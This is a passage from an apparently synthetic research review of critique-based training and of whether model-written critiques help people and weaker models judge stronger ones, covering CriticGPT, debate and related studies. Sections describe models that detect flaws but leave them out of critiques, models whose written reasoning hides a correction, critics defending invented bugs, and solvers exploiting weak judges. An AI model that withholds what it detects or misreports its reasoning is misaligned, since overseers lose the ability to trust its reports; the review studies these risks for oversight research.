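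In the latest version, the gains over Dr. GRPO are 4.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 3.8 for Qwen3-8B. The 21.6-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base is not measured against Dr. GRPO. The paper compares that model only with results that other groups obtained from different training data.

Much of the advantage also comes from a few problems. All eight tests count equally in the average, but AMC 2023 has only 40 problems here and AIME 2024 has only 30. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Critique-GRPO solved nine more AMC problems and two more AIME problems than Dr. GRPO. Those eleven problems account for 3.7 points of the 4.4-point advantage.

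Adding critiques and revisions without the special weighting raised the average for Qwen2.5-7B-Base only from 42.66 to 43.95. Adding the weighting raised it by another 3.1 points. The weighting applies only to the revisions, so it could not have helped without them, but the solver evidently learns little from a good revision unless the update emphasises the revision's unlikely words.

### Learning to write critiques

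In critique fine-tuning, which Wang, Yue and Chen proposed in 2025, the solver learns to write critiques instead of answers. In each training example, the model is given a problem and a solution and learns to produce a critique. After training, it answers new problems in the usual way. Learning to critique could improve these answers if the two tasks need the same knowledge. For example, a solution might count the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 3 as 100 − 50 − 33 = 17. To explain the error, a model has to work out that the multiples of 6 were subtracted twice, and it needs the same fact to get the correct answer, 33.

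Zhang and colleagues compared this method with others. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base's average score from 32.04 to 34.76, slightly above the 33.04 from training on expert solutions. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.23 with this method and 56.25 with expert solutions. Reinforcement learning did far better on both models. The researchers were promoting a different method, so a more careful run of this one might do better.

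The style of the critiques also matters. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length, on an existing set of short critiques. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6 to 44.8 per cent.

They therefore had each model write its own long critiques. The model answered a problem, criticised the answer, and kept the critique if the critique's conclusion agreed with the reference answer. This filter can let through a critique with an invented flaw, as DeepSeekMath-V2's reward could before meta-verification.

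As a control, the researchers trained the same models on an equal number of the models' own correct solutions. The table shows average accuracy on four tests, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Model | Before | Own correct solutions | Own critiques | Own critiques, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 | – |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 47.2 | 46.1 | 47.3 | 50.7 |
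| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 | 65.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 | – |

Training on critiques beat training on solutions for all four models, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. This is a good comparison because the same model produced both sets of examples and the sets were equal in size. But the critiques may have helped partly by providing harder examples. A critique that corrects a wrong answer contains a correct solution to a problem the model had just failed, while a collection of the model's correct solutions may contain more easy problems.

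The last column is for training that adds reinforcement learning. GPT-4o finds the places in the solver's reasoning where it checks itself and gives those checks a score from 0 to 10. The score depends on whether each check is truthful, leads to a correction, names a specific error, involves real verification and moves the reasoning forward. If a check calls a correct step wrong, or a wrong step correct, the score can be at most 2. The training combines this score with a reward for the right answer.

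This second stage added 3.4 points for each of the two models. To see which reward was responsible, the researchers trained DeepScaleR-1.5B with each reward alone and followed its accuracy on AIME 2024. Both runs levelled off at 42 to 44 per cent, while the combined reward peaked near 49. However, in their main results they report 44.2 per cent for the finished model on that test, about the same as the runs with one reward. The evidence for rewarding good reflection is therefore weaker than it would appear from the peak alone.

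Wang and colleagues also report that reflection became more effective. They measured this as the share of reflection words, such as "wait", that occur in responses with a correct final answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this share rose from 0.38 to 0.54 over both stages. But the share tends to rise with accuracy, whatever the reason for the improvement, and would equal accuracy if every response contained the same number of these words. The increase therefore can't show that reflection produced the correct answers.

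### A teacher that follows the student's mistake

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solution and the teacher provides a target for each next word. The student's score for a word is:

log(teacher's probability for the word) − log(student's probability for the word)

Training makes words with a positive score more likely. This works well if the teacher continues correctly from whatever the student has written, but *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that it often does not. The researchers tested the teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 85 wrong student solutions to problems it could usually solve. The teacher was right 82 per cent of the time when it started from scratch, but only 29 per cent of the time when it continued from near the end of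 the student's solution. In the latter case, 35 per cent of its continuations ended in the student's own wrong answer. When the student's solution was correct, the teacher's accuracy stayed at 93 per cent or higher.

In the counting problem, a teacher that reads "so 83 are divisible by either" is likely to subtract 83 from 100. It then gives a high probability to the words that lead to 17, and the student learns to write them.

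The same teacher could still point out errors when the researchers asked it to. They had another model, Qwen3-8B, check each reported error against the reference answer and assign one of four labels. For the count, the labels would work like this:

| Passage reported as an error | Label |
|---|---|
| Step 3, "83 are divisible by either" | New error |
| Step 4, "17 are divisible by neither" | Propagated error, valid except that it uses the wrong 83 |
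| A closing line, "Answer: 17" | Restatement of an earlier wrong result |
| Step 2, "33 are divisible by 3" | Not an error |

Between 73 and 81 per cent of the reports had one of the first three labels. This share hardly depended on how badly the teacher did when continuing the solution. Issue recall is unknown, and the share is a generous measure of issue precision, because a critic that reported only step 4 and the closing line would score 100 per cent without finding the original mistake.

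The labels are only an audit of the critic. Training does not use them, so their effect on accuracy is also unknown. The training method, CriticOPD, works as follows:

1. The student writes a solution. If it is right, ordinary distillation follows.
2. If it is wrong, the teacher reads it with the reference answer and lists the errors, each with a quotation and a short fix.
3. The student keeps its solution up to the last reported error, reads the critique and the reference answer, and writes the rest again.
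4. The teacher scores the new part with the critique in view. The update treats the student as if it had never seen the critique.

The student therefore practises recovering from its own mistakes while they are still in the text. The critique also makes the teacher more reliable. Three-quarters of the way through the rewritten part, the teacher could reach the right answer 67 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent at the same point in the original.

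The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests over three training runs, with no critic present. In RelayOPD, the strongest competing method, the teacher writes short parts of the student's solution.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.43 | 34.07 |
| GRPO | 21.06 | 45.38 |
| Critique-GRPO | 14.23 | 31.85 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 34.80 | 50.08 |
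| RelayOPD | 38.10 | 53.68 |
| CriticOPD | 38.86 | 54.65 |

CriticOPD beats ordinary distillation by 4.1 and 4.6 points, but it beats RelayOPD, which uses no critiques, by less than one point. Its students also write much longer responses. The larger one averages 10,200 tokens, compared with 5,300 after ordinary distillation. If responses longer than about 16,000 tokens count as wrong, its score drops to 50.32, practically the same as the 49.99 for ordinary distillation. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, it scores lower than ordinary distillation. The gain over ordinary distillation therefore depends on allowing long responses.

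A more direct test supports the claim that the student learned to recover from errors. The researchers had both students continue partial solutions to problems outside the training data. The students did equally well when the beginning was correct, but the CriticOPD student was right 2.3 percentage points more often when the beginning came from a wrong solution.

When another group ran Critique-GRPO, both students ended up worse than before training and far behind ordinary GRPO. This is a reason to be cautious about the earlier gains. The students were smaller, and the critique ended with the reference answer, so the solver may have learned from revisions that just copied that answer. Researchers also tend to put less effort into tuning a rival's method. Still, Critique-GRPO's benefits apparently depend on details of the set-up.

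### Better answers under criticism

*ReCrit*, from May 2026, has the solver answer each science question before and after a comment, and sets these rewards:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

The solver's reward is 1.1 higher if it repairs a wrong answer than if it leaves it wrong, and 1.6 lower if it damages a right answer than if it keeps it. If a change is as likely to repair a wrong answer as to damage a right one, changing the answer raises the expected reward only when the first answer has at least a 59 per cent chance of being wrong. With a reward for the final answer alone, the threshold would be 50 per cent, so this reward should make the solver more careful about changing answers.

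Qwen3.5-4B's average accuracy after the comment rose from 38.15 to 51.49 per cent on three science tests, compared with 41.71 per cent for Critique-GRPO. On the larger Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy rose from 45.40 to 55.59 per cent.

These figures measure answers given after a critique, not unaided reasoning. The average score for the 4-billion-parameter model's first answers fell from 39.2 per cent before training to 37.9 per cent after, while the larger model's rose by 1.3 points. By the definition at the start of this section, almost none of ReCrit's gain is a lasting improvement in how the solver answers new problems alone, and the lasting improvement is in how it responds to being questioned.

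The comments are templates that challenge the answer, ask for verification or express agreement without mentioning anything in the solution, so they aren't critiques in this report's sense either. Yet the smaller model corrected 22.8 per cent of all earth science answers after reading one. The solver must already have had the knowledge, and the comment mainly gave it another chance to use it. Some of the gain also comes from a separate model that reads the candidate answers and chooses the final one, which accounted for 2.6 of the 10.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B.

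### How much the content of the critique contributes

A solver trained with critiques usually gets other advantages too. It makes extra attempts at each problem, it may learn from a stronger model, and the feedback may reveal the reference answer. The cleanest way to isolate the effect of the critique is to keep the training the same and change only the text the solver reads before it revises. Critique-GRPO and CriticOPD both include such comparisons. The scores are averages over each study's own tests.

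| Feedback before revision | Critique-GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Critique-GRPO, Qwen3-8B | CriticOPD, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision (Dr. GRPO or ordinary distillation) | 42.66 | 64.46 | 50.18 |
| Says only that there is an error | 44.62 | 66.03 | 53.11 |
| Gives the right answer, without a critique | 45.30 | 66.29 | 48.67 |
| Critique | 47.08 | 68.26 | 53.72 |
| Critique and right answer | – | – | 54.57 |

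The second row controls for extra attempts, since the solver revises just as it does with a full critique. In Critique-GRPO, this message accounts for a little over 40 per cent of the total gain, and the critique adds another 2.5 and 2.2 points. In CriticOPD, it accounts for 83 per cent of the gain from critiques without answers, and the critique's text adds only 0.6 points, which is close to the difference that chance alone could produce between two training runs.

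The comparison in CriticOPD probably understates the value of critiques, because even a student that reads only the generic message restarts where the critic found the last error. Tyen and colleagues found that an error's location is valuable by itself. The results in Critique-GRPO are uncertain because the tests are small. Five problems on AMC and AIME account for 1.8 of the 2.5 points that critiques added for Qwen2.5-7B-Base.

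In CriticOPD, giving the student only the right answer worked worse than ordinary distillation. The student probably learned to state a known answer without deriving it. A solver trained on "the answer is 33" could write 33 after the same faulty step 3, which doesn't help on a new problem. Disclosing answers can make revisions look better while making the trained solver worse.

A stronger critic seems unnecessary. When Qwen3-8B criticised its own answers during Critique-GRPO, it reached 68.13 per cent, almost the same as with GPT-4o as the critic. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a specialised critic with 7 billion parameters did slightly better than GPT-4o (47.98 against 47.08). In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, training on critiques from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 gave 60.2 per cent on AIME 2024, the same as training on the model's own critiques. Self-critique therefore looks promising as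 a source of training examples, even though it often fails to improve a single answer.

Reference answers are harder to remove from training. CriticOPD's "critique" row hides the answer from the student, but the critic still has it while looking for errors. Wang and colleagues use reference answers to choose which critiques to keep, and Critique-GRPO and ReCrit require a way to identify which answers deserve a reward. The solver in DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to write proofs without an answer key, but it learned from its critic's scores. Shao and colleagues did not test whether training on the text of the critiques would have improved it more.

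## Whether written critiques help people and weaker judges

Most of the training methods in the previous section rely on reference answers. A new proof, a long program or a research plan has none, so a person or another model has to judge the work. If this judge knows less than the solver, the solver can learn to write answers that look right but contain errors the judge misses.

### Why the judge needs something to check

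A person who reads the solution to the counting problem may accept 17 because every line looks reasonable. A score of 0.1 would indicate that something is wrong, but they would have to trust the score or redo the count. The critique "step 3 counts the multiples of 6 twice" gives them one claim to check, which takes a few seconds. Critiques could therefore let judges confirm flaws they could not have found alone.

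For this to work, four things have to be true:

- the critic states the flaws it detects
- the judge can check a stated flaw more easily than find it
- the judge notices when a reported flaw does not exist
- the judge keeps looking for flaws that the critic missed

Saunders and colleagues admit that checking is not always easier. To judge a plan for solving climate change, a person may first need the answer to a complex economic question, which may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

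### Flaws hidden in summaries

Saunders and colleagues tested critiques on summaries that cover one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. They collected more than 6,000 such summaries and trained language models on examples of people writing, criticising and revising summaries. Each model learned all of these tasks, so the critic had the same knowledge as the solver.

In the main experiment, paid annotators listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone. Others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by how helpful the model predicted they would be, and could copy or edit them. The summaries came from the model, from people trying to write good ones, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

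Annotators given critiques reported about 50 per cent more flaws than annotators working alone, and took about as long. They reported a flaw in 78 per cent of the model's summaries and rated the summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 54 per cent and 5.6 for those working alone.

The summaries with hidden flaws help rule out the possibility that annotators listed more flaws only because they copied false issues. The person who hid each flaw knew what it was and also judged the other issues that annotators reported.

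| Summaries with a hidden flaw | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Reported issues that the author considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid issues per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Both figures in the first row have a standard error of 5 points, so a gap of 18 points would arise by chance only about once in 100 experiments. Issue precision hardly changed, but the lists were longer, so the number of invalid issues also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Even with critiques, annotators missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

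The task was also easy for people, who needed at most about ten minutes per summary, so the experiment can't show that critiques help people with work they can't evaluate. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and most were omissions from the summary. The annotators also had to find flaws, not decide whether to accept an answer. Saunders and colleagues first tried having people compare answers, but found that task harder to work with.

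The same critiques were less clearly useful for revision. Critique-based revision appeared to beat direct revision only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful, which takes extra computation. With roughly equal computation, choosing the best of eight fresh answers worked about as well, and choosing the best of eight direct revisions seemed to work better. The results were noisy, and the smaller models gained almost nothing from either kind of revision.

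### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

Larger models gave summaries that were harder to criticise, but they also wrote more helpful critiques of them. A critic can still leave out part of what it has detected. Saunders and colleagues looked for such omissions by measuring a model's performance in three ways:

- as a generator: the average quality of one answer
- as a discriminator: the quality of the better-looking of two answers, where the model chooses by estimating how likely each is to contain a flaw
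- as a critic: the quality of the better-looking of two answers, where the model criticises both and a person decides which critiques are valid and how serious the flaws are

Generator-discriminator-critique gaps are the differences between these measures. The gap between discriminator and critic matters most for oversight. If the discriminator's choices are better than those based on its critiques, the model has information about the answers that the critiques do not convey to a person.

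Suppose a model answers the counting problem twice, with 17 and 33. As a discriminator, it rates 17 as very likely to be flawed, so it chooses 33. As a critic, it objects to 17 only on the grounds that the number in step 2 should be 34. A person who checks this finds it false and has no reason left to prefer 33.

The discriminator did better than the critic on summaries and on a logic task that involved finding true-or-false values to satisfy a list of conditions. The critic did better on addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models grew.

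The gap is an imperfect measure of unstated knowledge. A discriminator can use clues that aren't flaws, such as the writing style of an annotator whose summaries are often poor. The critic also has an advantage, because it can guess at flaws and leave the person to discard the bad guesses. These models date from 2022 and were trained without reinforcement learning, so the size of their gap is weak evidence about current critics. The newer critics that Kong and colleagues tested may still have such a gap, since they scored lower when their reasons counted.

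A model can correct an error without writing that it found one. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of models that think at length before they answer. The models then continued from the mistake. In one example, the model carried the mistake through its reasoning to a conclusion of $20, but gave the correct final answer of $18.

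On school arithmetic, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family corrected the mistake without stating the correction in 55 to 78 per cent of cases. They corrected it openly in their reasoning in fewer than 6 per cent. The small model Qwen3-4B made open corrections in 42.7 per cent of cases and unstated ones in 20.1 per cent.

The models might have memorised the answers, or ignored the faulty reasoning and started again. Phan and colleagues repeated the test with unpublished problems, and separately hid the question, leaving only the reasoning. The models still corrected errors without saying so. Even with the question hidden, though, a model could have started again using numbers in the reasoning.

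Models made unstated corrections much less often when no mistakes had been inserted. At most 1.9 per cent of all cases had wrong reasoning followed by a right answer. This figure is low partly because the reasoning was usually right. In the model with the highest figure, about 11 per cent of the cases with wrong reasoning ended in a right answer.

The experiment shows that written reasoning can omit a correction that changed the answer. A judge who reads only the text cannot see that correction, and might reject a right answer because the reasoning above it contains a real error. Nobody asked these models for a critique, so the experiment does not show whether they would have reported the mistake if asked.

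### Bugs in computer code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tests critiques on code, which is harder material than summaries. Its critic, CriticGPT, belongs to OpenAI's now several-generations-old GPT-4 family. It reads a programming request and ChatGPT's code, quotes the lines it flags as faulty, and comments on each.

They trained it as follows:

1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to ChatGPT's code and describes it as if reporting it in a code review.
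2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code, which should miss the bug in at least one of three attempts. Otherwise the bug is too easy.
3. The contractor rates several critiques of the code. The ratings cover whether a critique caught the bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it invented problems or complained about trivial ones, and how helpful it was overall.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings.
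5. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Inserting the bugs gives the contractor at least one flaw known to be real, which makes it easier to tell a good critique from one that only sounds good. Contractors agreed less about which critiques of unaltered code were better, and critics trained only on those ratings did much worse.

McAleese and colleagues let developers adjust the balance between missed and invented bugs with a search. The search forces the critic to quote another passage and comment on it, samples four continuations, keeps the two with the best reward-model scores, and repeats this for four rounds. It produces 28 critiques in total and chooses the one with the highest value of:

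reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages

Critiques are ranked by their reward-model score plus λ times their number of comments. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, while another has five comments and a score of 0.4. The short critique ranks higher when λ is 0.1 (1.2 to 0.9), but the long one does when λ is 0.3 (1.9 to 1.6). A higher λ therefore favors longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more false issues. McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting would help human reviewers most.

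Experienced contractors reviewed the same code as the critic, taking a median of about 50 minutes per example. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases when the errors were ChatGPT's own, and in more than 80 per cent when contractors had inserted the bugs.

The lower figure better reflects ordinary use, and it may understate the critic's advantage because the test used only errors that a person had already caught. But the critic had learned from the ratings of contractors in the same pool, so it may have been good at writing critiques they liked. The human reviewers also wrote fewer comments and sometimes did not know the software library being used.

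In another test, contractors began with CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but no more so than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments, so people can evidently recognise some false issues. They added their own comments less often, either because CriticGPT had left little to find or because they had stopped looking.

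CriticGPT also found problems in answers that people had already approved. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24 per cent of these reviews, the contractor agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second annotator gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers.

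The 24 per cent seems to cover only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6 per cent covers "flawless" answers in general, so it doesn't follow that critiques made people four times as likely to find problems. If the critic flagged half of all answers, it led to lower ratings for 12 per cent of all answers. If it flagged a quarter, it led to lower ratings for 6 per cent, the same as a second reading. The critiques may also have persuaded some contractors to lower correct ratings.

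OpenAI wanted better reviews so that it could train better models, but this study did not test whether the reviews improved training. The programs were short, and CriticGPT still reported many bugs that did not exist.

### When people repeat the AI's mistakes

A judge with a critic may search less carefully for flaws that the critic has missed. Neither OpenAI study measured this directly. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to it by testing how often people correctly answer a question that an AI model gets wrong, with and without AI assistance.

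They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people, on 3,957 questions about facts, reasoning, bias, values, and deceptive or unsafe behaviour by AI systems. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's. The study compared unassisted people with people who had one of two kinds of help:

- Candidate answers: Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, gave up to three possible answers, each with a short rationale. They appeared in random order, without the model's confidence.
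- Subtasks: Google's Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. People could edit these and answered the remaining parts themselves.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers from each group. For the middle column, the study reports the changes, and the percentages are calculated from its other figures.

| Assistance | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right | All questions |
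|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 36.7 | 76.2 | 62.5 |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 20.6 | 83.5 | 61.7 |
| None, compared with Gemini | 36.2 | 77.7 | 62.5 |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 21.8 | 89.2 | 64.5 |

Overall accuracy hides most of the effect because gains on some questions offset losses on others:

overall accuracy = share the AI gets right × human accuracy there + share the AI gets wrong × human accuracy there

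Gemini was right on 63.4 per cent of the questions. Subtasks raised people's accuracy on those questions by 11.5 points, which added 7.3 points to overall accuracy. On the 36.6 per cent that Gemini got wrong, subtasks lowered people's accuracy by 14.4 points, which took 5.3 points off the overall figure. The net gain was 2 points, which looks like a modest success.

For oversight, however, a human judge is needed for the questions that the AI gets wrong. Of the roughly 1,370 questions that Sonnet answered incorrectly, unassisted groups answered about 500 correctly, but groups that saw its candidate answers got only about 280 right. Assistance also made people worse at recognising when an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Unassisted groups recognised unsafe plans 89.7 per cent of the time, compared with 81.2 per cent for groups shown candidate answers and 84.9 per cent for groups given subtasks.

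Offering alternatives did not prevent this. In one set of questions about deception, Sonnet sometimes ranked a wrong candidate first when the right one was also available. In those cases, only 11 per cent of the people who chose a listed answer picked the right one, even though they could not see the ranking. The subtasks also often left people little to do. On questions about cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks.

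Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational and do not claim that assistance caused the differences. Each kind of help came from only one model, so the effects of method and model can't be separated. The assistants had no web search, while the models in the comparison had it on two of the eight datasets. Results varied a lot between datasets. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a test about bias, but candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on a test of facts.

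Neither kind of help was a critique. People can adopt a candidate answer, whereas an issue raised in a critique gives them a reason to doubt an answer they already have. A critic that finds the real flaw should therefore make people more likely to correct a wrong answer. The risk is in cases where the critic finds nothing.

Suppose a person working alone finds 40 per cent of flaws. A critic reports 60 per cent of them, and the person confirms 90 per cent of those reports, which catches 54 per cent of all flaws. If the person keeps searching as carefully as before and finds 40 per cent of the flaws the critic missed, the total rises to 70 per cent. If the person stops searching, the total stays at 54 per cent, which is still better than working alone, but every flaw the critic misses goes undetected. A solver trained on these judgements would not be penalised for those flaws and could learn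 to produce more of them.

Shi and colleagues suggest giving people evidence without the model's verdict, or asking them to make their own judgement before they see any advice. Earlier work found that people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence alone. A critic could likewise list issues without an overall verdict, but the study did not test that.

### A weaker model as the judge

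Researchers can test the same argument on harder tasks by using a weaker model in place of a person. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) does this with 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples. Hidden tests or exact solutions show which answers are right.

A strong model, the solver, writes an answer. The same model, acting as critic, then says whether it agrees and why. Solver and critic can then argue, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. In the main control, called consultancy, the solver defends its answer without a critic. In a simpler control, the judge sees only the answer.

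The table gives gains in macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100. This measure averages the judge's performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Debate, compared with the solver's defence | One critique, compared with the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 |
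| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | +2.3 |

Three judges improved a great deal, and two showed no clear change. For the three that improved, a single critique was enough, since the rebuttals that followed changed only 1 to 6 per cent of their verdicts. They improved largely because they approved fewer wrong answers, which is useful in training because approving a wrong answer rewards a mistake.

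Critiques help less when the judge is already good without them. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-35B a simpler prompt, it judged better from the answer alone, and the gain from a critique fell from 18.5 to 10.1 points. When they replaced it with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic, the gain was 4.6 points under the original prompt. With a critique, the two judges scored almost the same, 84.6 and 84.7.

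The critique therefore brought the weaker judge up to the stronger model's level, but the judge may have improved by adopting the critic's verdict. All three judges that improved scored within 3 points of their critic. The study has no condition in which the judge sees the verdict without the reasons, so it can't show how much the reasons contributed.

A review of the transcripts by another model, Claude Opus, suggests that the three judges that improved did check the critiques. Claude Opus looked for signs that a judge had done its own verification, such as working through an example. It found them in at least 97 per cent of the correct verdicts these three judges gave after reading one critique. For the other two judges, a critique seemed to replace their own work. The share of correct verdicts with signs of verification fell from 67 to 16 per cent for gpt-oss-20B and from 61 to 25 per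 cent for Qwen3-4B. No person has checked a sample of Claude Opus's labels.

In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was also no more accurate than the judge working alone, so even a careful judge would have gained little from its critiques. Five pairs are too few to tell whether this or the judges' failure to check explains the result.

Two programming examples show the difference between using a critique and ignoring it. In the first, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The critic wrote that the program allowed sums that were too small. The judge then checked a three-node case of its own, where the smallest possible sum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and correctly rejected the program.

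In the second, a critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0, but misstated that output as 0. The program actually gave 4, and the right output was 1. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule that printed 1 for n = 0, and approved the program with 99 per cent confidence.

The critics also made mistakes. The error rates below are calculated from the study's counts, but the puzzle figures for false rejections are based on only one or two cases per critic.

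| Critic | Task | Share of its rejections that hit right answers | Share of wrong answers it approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 3% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 8% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programs | 15% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programs | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 33% | 37% |

The critics therefore more often approved a wrong answer than rejected a right one. These figures cover only verdicts, so they don't show when a critic rejected a wrong answer for an invented reason.

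In one false rejection, the critic, Claude Opus 4.6, worked out the puzzle's rule correctly and predicted the same row of numbers as the solver. It then misread a 6 in the solver's row as a 7 and objected that 7 was not an allowed colour. The solver quoted the row again, but the critic repeated its claim.

In another case, the critic, Qwen3.5-122B, traced a correct program by hand and left out a step that reduces a counter. Its trace ended in −1, but the program actually outputs 3, as expected. The solver pointed out the missing step, and the critic repeated its trace.

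False issues of this kind were more common for programs than for puzzles. The researchers' explanation is that a made-up puzzle rule has to fit several worked examples, while a made-up trace of a program can convince anyone who does not run it. The judges in this study could only read the code. A judge who ran the program would have seen that it outputs 3 and could have dismissed the objection at once.
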